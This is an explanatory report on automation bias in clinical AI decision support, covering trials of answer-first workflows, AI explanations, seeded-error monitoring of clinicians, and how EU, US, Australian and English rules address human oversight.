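Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they can rely on the machine, usually by requiring them to give their own answer first. To answer, the clinician has to look at the evidence and form a hypothesis. The machine's advice should then work as a second opinion instead of a starting point.

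In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. The physician-first group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. The three-point gap could easily be due to chance, since the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, the AI-first group did 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). The AI alone scored about 90%, so physicians who answered first may have made less use of good advice.

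Cases also took longer when the physician answered first, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 when the AI answered first. After Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about half an hour over 20 such cases.

The researchers planted no errors in this trial, so it can't show whether answering first protects people from wrong advice. After physicians in the second group saw the AI's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%.

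When physicians answered first, their answers also influenced the AI. Physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's output often matched them even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the physician had answered first, compared with 3% where the AI had answered first. Such agreement may make a physician more confident, although it adds no evidence. It also makes the two orders harder to compare, because physicians who answered first may have received less independent advice.

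Lopez, Everett and colleagues measured this anchoring in 21 versions of eight models, using 61 published cases (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, 2026). When they added a simulated clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, the share of the models' own lists that included that diagnosis fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters considered potentially fatal.

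Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three models tested. The researchers also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this method, the models repeated 5% of potentially fatal suggestions on average, down from 32%, but it requires 20 times as much computing. More simply, the software could produce and store its answer before the doctor types anything, then display it afterwards.

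Even when advice is independent, answering before seeing it may not protect people. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half of the participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's.

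Overall, answering first did not help. On the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, participants who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is weak evidence that the procedure does harm, because each group had only 24 people and the researchers had mismatched the sound and picture in those recordings. But it is a poor result for a safeguard, because the participants who answered first had already written down their own answers and could have kept them.

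Falling self-confidence may explain why they didn't. As the AI got worse, participants became less sure of their own first answers, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI, and only six of the 48 mentioned, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, and suspect this led participants to blame themselves. If so, the accuracy reminder in the nudge trial could backfire when a tool deteriorates, because the figure shown would be out of date.

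A hospital might still want doctors to answer first so that they keep practising. Neither experiment lasted long enough to test whether answering first preserves skill.

### When explanations help

Explanations are supposed to let people judge an answer by its reasons. Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues published a test of this in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. They saw the AI's answer alone, with an explanation written by an LLM, or with pictures of similar conditions.

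Explanations made laypeople follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other formats did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the answer alone.

The physicians resisted wrong advice better, but explanations did not improve their accuracy more than the answer alone did. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the answer alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help a physician decide when to ask a colleague.

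Physicians are not always so resistant. In the pilot study of skin lesions described earlier, wrong AI output reduced GPs' diagnostic accuracy by 24 percentage points. Care workers may be more like the laypeople in Xu's study. Someone who photographs a resident's rash at night may have no training in skin disease and no doctor nearby, and a fluent explanation could persuade them that the rash can wait. Xu's study did not test care workers, so this is only a plausible risk.

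HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that people relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view, and that they often found vague explanations more convincing. The first result supports having people answer before they see the AI's advice, which the heart-sound experiment did not support. Perhaps people who have committed to an answer can resist a persuasive explanation but not repeated disagreement from a machine they believe is 96% accurate.

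The format of an explanation can also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. In the table, the ranges reflect whether the explanation was correct, and following the list means giving its first diagnosis.

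| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over no LLM | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for first choice | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step format produced a statistically significant gain over no LLM. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that its reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step argument as with almost no explanation, though they followed right ones somewhat more often. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so part of the gain came from better advice. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was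 no longer significant, though it remained in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy.

The danger of the list is clearer, although these percentages come from only seven cases in which its first diagnosis was wrong. In one case, a woman with a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and growths in her liver had melanoma that had spread from the eye. GPT-4's list of five conditions omitted melanoma. The step-by-step version connected the long blindness to a tumour that began in the eye. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities.

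These results suggest that an explanation helps people detect errors when it makes a claim they can check and they know enough to check it. A radiologist who reads "This eye has been blind for years" can go back to the patient's history, but a layperson who reads "The lesion has features typical of eczema" can judge only whether it sounds plausible. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that even a good argument may not reflect how the LLM reached its answer.

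*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on LLM second opinions, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

Longer explanations also take more time to read. The step-by-step texts averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the shortest format. At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, the extra words add about half a minute per case, or about 15 minutes over 30 cases.

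### Evidence that is quick to check

A different approach is to make advice easier to check instead of lengthening the argument for it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. Choudhury and colleagues suggest this is one reason participants in their experiment accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

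Suppose a doctor writes 40 prescriptions a day and has to check a kidney result for each. If the result is on another screen and takes a minute to find, the checks take 40 minutes, and the doctor will probably skip most of them. If the result appears beside the advice and takes three seconds to read, the checks take two minutes. An AI scribe could link each sentence of a note to the moment in the recording that supports it.

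Some evidence suggests that people use visible steps to judge an answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked the outputs of several AI systems, including one whose use of tools they could follow. They rejected that system's reasoning as circular or invented in 50 cases, and in 49 of these they also declined to rank its output first. Physicians over-relied more on the AI that did not use tools, and also distrusted its correct outputs more. But a ranking records what physicians say they would rely on, and they might act differently with a patient waiting.

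Evidence also persuades people, so it has to be easy to check. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians usually gave up a right answer if they thought a citation supported the LLM's wrong one. Doctors can notice a citation in a second, but they need several minutes to read the source. A laboratory value copied straight from the record, with its date, is much safer because the doctor can read it at a glance and the LLM has not reworded it.

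This approach should rarely lead users to reject good advice, because accurate facts will usually support a correct recommendation. But it can't expose every error. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians did not override a worthless classification even after seeing every outcome, and that error could not have been detected from any single patient's screen.

### Withholding doubtful advice

If software can detect when its advice is likely to be wrong, it could withhold that advice. The break-even rule gives the error rate above which this would help. In the earlier example, where doctors got 75% of cases right alone, 85% after right advice and 45% after wrong advice, that rate was 25%. The same limit applies to any group of cases, so the software should give advice only where its chance of error is 25% or lower.

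Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and it withholds advice in the 200 cases where it is least confident, which include 60 of its errors. Withholding the wrong advice in those 60 cases prevents 18 mistakes, but withholding the right advice in the other 140 causes 14. The net gain is only four correct diagnoses in 1,000 cases, because most of the withheld advice was right. If the 200 cases included 90 of the errors, the gain would be 16. The value of withholding advice therefore depends on how well the tool's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which can change if its patients change.

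In the skin study, the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when images had atypical features or irrelevant marks, according to HospiMedica. This suggests that people and software could usefully divide cases. Everett and colleagues cite an earlier system by Wilder and colleagues for detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes, which learned to be most accurate on the cases pathologists most often got wrong and to defer to them on the rest. But the trials described here did not test whether clinicians make better decisions when a tool withholds its doubtful advice.

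When the software withholds advice, the doctor loses whatever time the advice would have saved. A blank screen could also cause omission errors, so the software should display a message that it has no recommendation and give the reason.

### What training can do

Training teaches people how a tool fails so they know when to check its advice more closely. There is little evidence on how well this works for LLMs because trials have often trained every participant, leaving no untrained group for comparison. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, and errors planted in the LLM's advice still lowered their scores. The nudge trial required every participant to have at least ten hours of training.

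This much training does not make people immune to automation bias. It may still help, since untrained physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14, but they might also have lost the same 14. Training alone does not explain the benefit of the nudge, because both groups were trained, but the lights may work only for physicians who already know why an LLM can be confidently wrong.

A trial could settle this by randomly assigning physicians to training or no training, and then to right or wrong advice. Suppose untrained physicians score 20 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and trained physicians score 12 points lower. Training would then have narrowed the gap by eight points. The researchers would also have to compare the two groups' scores with right advice. If trained physicians scored five points lower than untrained ones with right advice, only three of the eight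 points would come from better scores with wrong advice, and the training would have made physicians more suspicious but not much more selective.

Medical schools have begun to teach the subject earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot. According to its introduction, evaluations of automation bias at this stage of training remain limited.

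Training takes no time during a consultation, but a 20-hour course for 100 doctors takes 2,000 hours in total, roughly a year's work for one doctor. A course also can't show a doctor which of the day's 40 recommendations is wrong, so it probably works best alongside a screen that helps the doctor find it.

### Whether the effects last

None of these trials has shown a lasting effect. Physicians in the trials by Qazi and by Everett took part in a single session of about an hour, and the experiments on heart sounds and radiology scans did not follow participants over time either. People tend to notice a coloured light at first, but after six months of seeing orange lights beside correct advice, they may ignore them, just as hospital staff dismiss some alerts without reading them.

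Measures that require an extra action are especially likely to be used less over time. In the emergency department trial reported by Yesil, doctors opened the AI less as their shifts went on. Doctors who must enter an answer before seeing the advice can't skip the step as easily, but they can type anything to get past it, and a hospital that only counted completed answers would not notice.

### Redesigning a medication screen

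An 84-year-old care home resident has a urinary infection. The software recommends nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that doctors generally avoid when a patient's kidney function is below 45 on the usual laboratory scale. Her record shows 52, but that result is eight months old, and her kidney function is now 38.

On the original screen, the doctor sees the drug and dose, a badge giving the software's accuracy as 94%, and a well-written paragraph on why nitrofurantoin suits older patients with this infection. The doctor accepts the recommendation, which takes one click, whereas rejecting it would require a typed explanation.

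| Part of the screen | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The recommendation fills in the prescription | The doctor chooses a drug, then sees the recommendation |
| Independence | The software sees the doctor's choice | The software stores its answer before the doctor chooses |
| Confidence | One overall accuracy figure | A warning about any old or missing fact that matters for this drug |
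| Reasons | A paragraph written by an LLM | Kidney function, allergies and current drugs, copied from the record with dates |
| Doubtful cases | A recommendation as usual | No recommendation, with the reason |
| Disagreement | A typed explanation | One click and a short list of reasons, the same as for accepting |

On the redesigned screen, the doctor also chooses nitrofurantoin at first. Answering first does not prevent the mistake here, because the doctor and the software both rely on the old kidney result. The screen helps by showing "Kidney function 52, eight months ago" with a warning beside it and a message that the software won't recommend a drug without a newer result. The doctor can order an urgent blood test or choose an antibiotic that is safer if the patient's kidneys have got worse. If the test comes back at 38 and the software then recommends a different drug, the screen shows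 both choices side by side with the number that accounts for the difference.

Nobody has tested this combination, and it would sometimes withhold a correct recommendation from a patient whose kidneys had not changed. It also takes time. Suppose an ordinary prescription takes ten seconds longer and one with an old result takes a minute longer. For a doctor who writes 40 prescriptions a day, six of them with old results, the added time is:

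34 × 10 seconds + 6 × 60 seconds = 700 seconds, or nearly 12 minutes

The hospital could use the full procedure only for drugs that are dangerous at the wrong dose or in patients with weak kidneys. If that covered ten of the 40 prescriptions, and two of those ten had old results, the doctor would spend just over three extra minutes a day.

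## Monitoring use after deployment, and what the law requires

After redesigning its medication screen, a hospital still has to find out whether doctors are reading the warnings six months later. Injuries are a poor measure of this because skipped checks seldom do visible harm, so managers need measures that change before patients get hurt. The easiest to collect come from the software's logs, which record what people clicked but not what they read or thought.

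### Acceptance and override rates

An override rate is how often staff reject a tool's output, and a sudden change suggests that either the tool or its users have changed. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts. The paper argues against treating every override as a failure, because clinicians override for at least five reasons. A clinician may know something missing from the record, disagree with the advice on the same facts, lack time to act on it that day, have to follow a local protocol, or not feel able to carry it out.

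Developers could make software worse if they don't distinguish between clinicians' reasons for rejecting its recommendations. In a hypothetical example, 35 of 50 primary care doctors reject a correct recommendation to start a heart-failure drug because they are unsure of their own skill. A developer who treated those rejections as corrections would train the software to stop recommending the drug. Asking clinicians to select a reason for each rejection would help, though those in a hurry may click the first option.

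A high acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. Singh and colleagues also imagine a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations out of habit, which makes the acceptances almost useless for judging the advice. The invented figures below compare a careful reviewer who has a good tool with an inattentive reviewer who has a worse tool and rejects one output in 20 at random.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Good tool, careful reviewer | Worse tool, absent reviewer |
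|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong and rejected | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong and accepted | 5 | 190 |
| Deliberate errors caught, out of 100 | 90 | 5 |

Both reviewers accept 95% of outputs, but the absent one lets through 38 times as many errors. The hospital can tell them apart by the last row, because it planted those errors itself and so knows which outputs are wrong.

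### Unedited drafts and review time

The share of drafts that a doctor signs unedited can reveal a change in habits. If it rises from 15% to 45% in six months without a software update, somebody should compare a sample of that doctor's notes with the recordings. The share alone is weak evidence, as the Californian scribe pilot showed, because doctors who read carefully also leave correct drafts unchanged.

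Review time can show that a doctor did not read a whole note. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word note takes 100 seconds to read, so a doctor who signs it after five seconds has not read it all. A note that stays open for three minutes may not have been read either, because the doctor may have taken a phone call. The most useful figure is therefore the share of notes that doctors sign faster than anyone could read them, not the average time. If managers turn either measure into a target, staff can meet it by changing a word or leaving a window open.

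### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that an organisation deliberately puts into a tool's output to see whether staff catch it. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, with software that adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. In a hospital, the error must never reach a patient. The software can reveal the error as soon as the doctor tries to sign, before anything enters the record, or the hospital can use fictitious patients where the task allows it.

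Suppose a hospital seeds 100 serious errors among 10,000 scribe drafts in a month, and doctors catch 60. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is approximately:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) = 0.60 ± 0.10, or 50% to 70%

The formula assumes independent results, so the true uncertainty is larger if a few doctors account for most of the misses. Even so, a hospital that had set a minimum of 90% should not wait for more data. If the scribe itself makes a serious error in 5% of the drafts, and doctors catch those errors at the same rate, they miss about 200 of the 500 each month, with a range of 150 to 250 based on the interval.

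The hospital should next look at the 40 errors that doctors missed. If most were omissions in appointments with several speakers, it could stop using the scribe for those appointments, or lengthen them so the doctor can go through the summary with the patient. If the missed errors cluster at the end of clinics, the schedule is a more likely cause than the doctors' attitude. Meanwhile, a second person could check the drafts that could do the most harm.

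The hospital should then repeat the test with more seeded errors. If doctors caught 60 of 100 errors in the first round and 70 of another 100 in the second, the confidence interval for the change would run from a three-point fall to a 23-point rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 60% to 70%, the hospital would need about 360 seeded errors in each round. Individual scores are far less precise. A doctor who catches three of five errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the hospital should not use these results to discipline anyone.

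Tests with seeded errors can also mislead. Obvious errors make review look better than it is, and doctors who know about the test may read more carefully while it lasts. A reviewer who rejected every output would catch every seeded error, so the hospital also has to count how often staff wrongly change correct outputs. In a care home, a manager can run a simpler test by setting off a bed-exit alarm at three in the morning and timing the response, which tests the sensor, the pager and the staffing together.

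### Working without the tool

Seeded errors test how well people check a tool, but not how well they would do without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without AI. The comparison can show whether clinicians have lost skill and whether the tool still helps, but only if the cases and conditions are similar. Whether they were similar in the Polish colonoscopy study was in doubt.

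The measure also requires many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and another 820 from afterwards. A doctor who performs 200 a year would need about four years for each set, so the measure works better for a department than for an individual.

Scheduled AI-free sessions provide such cases and keep people in practice. They give misleading results if managers schedule them on quiet days or if doctors concentrate harder because they know they are being tested. They can also harm patients. If AI helps as much as it did in the two colonoscopy trials described earlier, doctors who examine ten patients without it would miss adenomas in about one patient that they would have found with AI. Stored cases avoid this harm. Readers in the NHS Breast Screening Programme already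 judge sets of difficult mammograms with known answers through a scheme called PERFORMS. Stored images are a poor substitute for live sessions when the skill is manual, such as steering a camera through the bowel.

### What organisations measure now

Organisations mostly measure what is easy to count. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six published evaluations of ambient scribes in real use. Five measured time savings and satisfaction. None made a structured comparison between AI notes and notes written by people, and none followed clinicians' reasoning over time. Ekstrom worked alone and chose the six as illustrations, and the organisations may have measured more than they published.

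Override rates are in routine use, at least one scribe vendor can supply edit data, and some radiotherapy staff have practised without AI every week. But seeded errors have mainly been used in experiments in this field, and regular AI-free sessions remain a proposal in most places. Ekstrom proposes following trainees at several sites to test whether those who use scribes learn to reason as well as those who don't. Ekstrom also suggests auditing scribes in stages, checking first whether they recognise words correctly, then whether they attribute them to the right speaker, and finally whether they leave out facts. This would help a hospital distinguish microphone problems from summarising problems.

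Incident reports describe how an error happened, which statistics alone don't show. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because reports may triple after a training day while errors fall. A useful report includes the software's version, its original output, what the user changed and whether anyone acted on the output. Without these details, an investigator may file an AI scribe's mistake as an ordinary clerical error.

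### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. *Article 14* (European Commission page, text in force since 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

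Hospitals and other users, which the Act calls deployers, have separate duties. European Commission's *Article 26* lists them. Deployers must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities
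- keep the system's logs for at least six months

A hospital that wants to compare this winter's overrides with last winter's should keep its override records for longer than six months, where data protection law allows.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

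| System | Duties begin |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage of patients | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market at those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems covers later sales of the same type and model. A private clinic could therefore buy an image reader in 2029 that falls outside these duties, if the maker first sold that model before August 2028 and has not changed its design since. The European Commission may also limit some duties where medical-device law already gives equal protection. The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applied. Providers and deployers must now take measures to help staff learn about AI, but no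 longer have to ensure that staff understand it sufficiently.

Article 14 requires that the person overseeing a system be able to understand and override it, but it sets no detection rate and does not require a hospital to prove that its reviewers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but would need something like a seeded-error test to find out whether doctors would use it.

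*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. A provider can warn about automation bias in the manual, but it cannot change conditions in a hospital, such as a long waiting list. Article 26 might cover such conditions if courts or regulators decide that the "necessary support" it requires includes time.

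### US guidance on decision support

In the United States, the main question is whether software counts as a medical device and so falls under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversight. The FDA's current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. It is final but not binding.

Decision support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, and its purpose must be to support a health professional's decision. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe how they built and tested the software, and that the output identify missing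 or unexpected patient data. The redesigned medication screen does something similar when it warns that a kidney result is old.

The guidance defines automation bias and mentions errors of both commission and omission. The FDA reasons that the bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion and remains a device. A program that estimates the risk of a future heart attack from a patient's records may be exempt from device rules, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours is not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes the FDA for still not explaining when a decision becomes time-critical. A GP with 28 patients to see may also lack time to review the basis for a routine recommendation,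 but the guidance focuses more on the urgency of the decision than on the GP's workload.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible. Developers may sometimes need to test whether users can understand the display, but hospitals do not have to show that clinicians review anything. Software that clinicians could check can therefore fall outside device regulation even if most of them never check it.

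### Guidance in Australia and England

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) gives more detailed instructions for using ambient scribes. Clinicians remain responsible for the note and must review every output for accuracy, ideally as soon as the appointment ends. They should look for invented content, missing information and bias, label the record as partly AI-generated, and report harm and near misses. The commission also asks them to keep notes on good and bad summaries, discuss these with colleagues at regular reviews, and tell the organisation and the developer if quality declines.

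These reviews could reveal model drift, and perhaps workflow drift if colleagues are candid about what they skip. But the commission asks for observations rather than a measured detection rate, and clinicians cannot record errors they miss. The guidance is not law. It dates from August 2025, and the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2026) still presented its AI guidance as current in May 2026. Australia does not generally regulate scribes as medical devices, though a scribe that suggests a diagnosis nobody mentioned to the patient may have to be listed on the national device register. In the state of Victoria, the Department of Health's *Ambient AI scribes advisory* (2026) adds that health services must update their privacy and information policies to fit the scribe they use.

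In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0160 requires NHS organisations that deploy health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, and continue managing the risks after the software goes live. In its April 2025 guidance on scribes, NHS England refers organisations to this standard and expects clinicians to check what the scribe has written. An organisation could record skipped checks in its hazard log and test whether its controls work by seeding errors, but the standard does not require that test.

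English care homes must also comply with general regulations from 2014, which the Care Quality Commission enforces. Providers must ensure that equipment is safe and that staff use it safely, and must have systems to monitor and reduce risks to residents. The regulations don't mention AI or set a maximum response time for fall alarms. An inspector can ask how a home knows its alarms work, and a record of timed tests would be much better evidence than a supplier's brochure.

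### Rules for insurers

American rules for insurers focus on who refuses care and on what grounds. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and the doctor's recommendations. A physician or another suitable health professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare explained that a plan may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay, but may not end post-acute care on that prediction alone. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege much the same practice, but the two men's cases date from 2022, before these requirements took effect.

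California went further for the insurers it regulates. SB 1120, a state law in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision. The tool must consider the patient's clinical history and not rely solely on group data. Insurers must also open the tool to inspection and periodically review its performance. Federal law probably displaces these rules for Medicare Advantage plans, as it displaced most of the claims against UnitedHealth.

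Both sets of rules require a qualified person and an individual decision, but neither requires an insurer to show that its reviewers would notice a wrong recommendation. A regulator could test this by giving reviewers case files with deliberate errors.

### Sensors outside medical-device law

Many eldercare sensors fall outside these safeguards because their makers do not sell them for a medical purpose. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the official text, confirms that activity monitors are not medical devices in the United States unless their makers intend or market them for such a purpose. According to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, the FDA's revised policy on low-risk wellness products clarifies when wearables that measure bodily functions can stay outside device rules.

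The maker's stated purpose matters in British and EU medical device law too. A motion sensor that alerts a daughter when her mother opens the fridge usually falls outside that law, as do many door sensors and plug monitors. An under-mattress sensor is a medical device if it is sold to diagnose a breathing disorder, but may not be if it is sold only to show whether a bed is occupied, even if a care home uses it to replace night rounds.

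A sensor that is not a medical device may also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements, since Annex III does not list the monitoring of care home residents. It does list AI that monitors and evaluates workers. If a home used AI to analyse its door sensors, the Act could therefore require human oversight when the system was used to check whether night staff had done their rounds, but not when it was used to detect whether a resident had fallen.
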